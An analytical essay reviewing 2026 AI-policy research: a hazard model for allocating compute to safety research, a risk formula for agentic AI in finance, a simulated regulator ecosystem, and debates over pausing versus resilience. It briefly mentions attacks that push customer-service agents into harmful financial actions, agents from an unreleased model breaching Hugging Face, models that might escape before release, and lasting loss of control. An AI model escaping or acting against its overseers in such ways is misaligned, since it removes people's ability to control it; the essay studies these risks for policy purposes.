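Mathematical models have more explicit assumptions than expert judgments do. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a developer should take compute from research on more capable models or from serving customers if a regulator demands more safety research. The regulator would impose such a rule, but it would take effect inside the developer.

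The model follows one developer from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, a journey of 18 months at full speed. The developer begins with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. The danger in any month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the danger of having a model that capable for a month, and the second, k, is the danger of each further step in capability. Slower research prolongs the first danger and doesn't change the number of steps, but it gives S more time to grow. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves all later danger.

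The regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If safety research takes compute only from customers, its share of compute can rise from 5 to nearly 15 per cent without delaying any new model. When the developer does more of this research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Early work helps more because knowledge gained in the second month reduces the danger in every month after it. The best rule that also slows capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

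Which source harms customers less depends on what happens when the capability research ends. If the developer can then give customers all its research chips, they lose a lot from each month of delay and do better to give up some service now. If customers can't use those chips, they lose little from delay, and capability research should slow as well. The answer changes when the customer share after completion is 63.5 per cent. It also depends on the starting shares. Gan cites the accounts of one frontier company that spends at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on things other than paying customers. For a company like that, slowing capability research harms customers less than cutting service, even if they could use every chip it released.

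The model assumes that safety research works, so its results are not evidence that it does. Gan took the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that figure to 40 per cent. The model also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, that the danger ends when the research does, and that officials can see how a company uses its chips, though in practice officials would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since some work is both. The model also leaves out competition between companies, which Gan's racing model suggests would cancel part of the benefit.

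Gan used the same framework in an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), to ask when a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay. These promises can conflict under the hazard equation. With the baseline figures in the compute paper and safety research at its original 5 per cent, S grows by 0.086 a month. A 12-month delay adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger of having a model of any given capability by 64 per cent. If the ceiling requires a larger cut, the developer must miss the deadline or put more compute into safety. If safety research gets no compute during the delay, the cut is only 40 per cent. S still grows half as fast in that case, because half of the learning in the baseline needs no dedicated compute.

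### Harm that nobody can undo

Gan's model asks how to make a catastrophe less likely. Another approach is to let some accidents happen and limit the damage. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, examine when that can work. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, and they adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, the equivalent is

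expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

If each step of a task has a chance *h* of going wrong, the probability that at least one of *T* steps goes wrong is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can recover. That share depends on whether somebody notices in time and can repair the damage. Blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of bank accounts an agent can open.

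Different actors control these factors. A developer can train a model to make fewer harmful choices, a deployer can limit its permissions, and a potential victim can keep backups. An attack can worsen all three factors at once, so multiplying their separate averages can understate the expected loss. In a simulation of customer-service agents, Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4 to 18 per cent per step, lowers the recoverable share from 85 to 25 per cent, and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Under the formula, these changes make the expected harm over 12 steps about 240 times greater. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, while the correct figure is $1,775. Attacks affected 3 per cent of sessions but accounted for 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions.

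Some harm is irreversible, such as a leaked database or a payment that no bank can recall. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that a company wants its average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions to stay below $2,500. They prove that if irreversible losses alone exceed such a limit, no amount of review or reversibility can bring losses back below it. Only prevention, which makes the action impossible, can do that. For example, an agent without access to the payment system can't send money abroad.

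The proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The paper's simulation is less strict. Reviewers block 90 per cent of the harmful actions they examine, and review can reduce irreversible losses to about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions. Each of these costs at least $50,000, so the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of sessions is still at least 0.066 × $50,000, or $3,300. Review therefore reduces losses, but not enough to meet the limit. At a million sessions a year, about 660 irreversible losses would still occur.

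The result is a good reason to put checks before an irreversible action instead of after it. A person who has to approve every foreign payment is called a reviewer, but if they pay attention, they prevent the loss as surely as a missing password does. The result applies less well to a pandemic, because the proof treats the irreversible loss as a fixed amount that later action can't shrink. In a pandemic, vaccines and quarantine can still save most of the people who would have been the next victims, even though nobody can bring back the first.

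Nagaraj and Lee also show that a shared cause of failure makes a large group of agents riskier. They calculate how much money a company would need to hold per agent to cover recoverable losses in all but the worst 1 per cent of cases. A company with one agent would need $2,245. With 256 independent agents, it would need $153 per agent, because they rarely fail together. With 256 agents built on the same model, it would need $782 per agent. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting society's dependence on any single model, which neither a developer nor its customers have much reason to do alone. All their dollar figures are illustrative.

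### A simulated regulator

A simulation could compare levels directly by changing one rule and keeping everything else the same. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents one that might eventually do this. It contains six AI developers, a testing organisation, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 simulated months. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while in others everybody follows fixed rules.

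The regulator sees only public information, such as test scores and reported incidents. It can publish warnings, ask for voluntary commitments, require disclosure, order audits and impose sanctions. An audit slows the company's research by 15 per cent for three months but can't block a release. In one example run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a month, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later.

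This is weak evidence that markets discipline companies faster than officials do, because it comes from a single run and the researchers wrote the rules for when customers leave. Real customers may react differently, and Anthropic's shares rose on their first day despite the summer's break-ins.

Dave and colleagues ran an experiment on whether test scores better reflect how well a model serves its users when the tests are kept secret, so that developers cannot tune their models to them. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on ten of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. One of the three measured clinical reasoning. Its secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, at which the models were strong, and less for medical knowledge, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to doctors.

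This is a useful warning for governments that plan to rely on secret tests, since a test can be impossible to cheat on and still measure the wrong thing. It doesn't show whether regulation makes developers safer. Dave and colleagues leave disclosure laws and audits of safety promises for later experiments. Those experiments will also be limited, because the researchers set how strongly each measure acts. The simulation can show how an audit's effect spreads through the market, but finding out how large that effect is will require studying real audits.

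### Early, late or at the point of use

People who campaign or write about AI policy have taken positions without such studies. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants to act as early in the chain as possible, through an international agreement to stop training the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can show that the models are safe. Its supporters argue that a model can be dangerous before its release, because someone may steal it or it may escape, and that a halt would be enforceable because few companies make the chips.

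In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That would leave time to adapt, so they favour resilience, meaning stronger defences and a better ability to recover. They oppose drastic policies such as confining powerful models to a few trusted companies, arguing that these are hard to enforce and create single points of failure.

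In an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued for assessing risk where people use a system. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. The danger depends on the link somebody adds and the person who receives it. Email filters and web browsers have access to this information, so they are a better place for the defence.

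The Hugging Face breach tests all three positions. PauseAI's supporters are right that danger can come before release, since most of the agents ran on a model that no customer had used. For the same reason, the slow spread of AI through the economy gave Hugging Face no protection. But resilience did help, since Hugging Face shut the agents out without OpenAI's assistance.

Resilience helps much less when the first failure does most of the damage. Hugging Face could repair its servers, but a society can't recover from a lasting loss of control, and it can recover only partly from an engineered pandemic. For such harms, Nagaraj and Lee's argument for prevention is a reason to act early, even though their work on shared models supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about single points of failure. A government that confined frontier AI to one very careful company would leave fewer actors who could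 cause a catastrophe, but it would also make everybody depend on the same model.

PauseAI's proposal has a different weakness. A pause that covered every developer would act like the common measure in the five-developer example, but with a much stronger effect, while a pause in one country would act more like one developer's precautions, and customers and researchers could move elsewhere. In Gan's model, part of the benefit of waiting also depends on continued safety research, some of which requires studying advanced models. A pause agreement would therefore have to specify which work may continue and how inspectors would recognise it.

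The argument for assessing risk at the point of use is strongest for fraud and other harms that depend on a particular victim. It also supports screening DNA orders, one of the better defences against biological weapons. In July 2026, however, people were using the dangerous system on OpenAI's own testing network, so an assessment at the point of use has to begin inside the developer.
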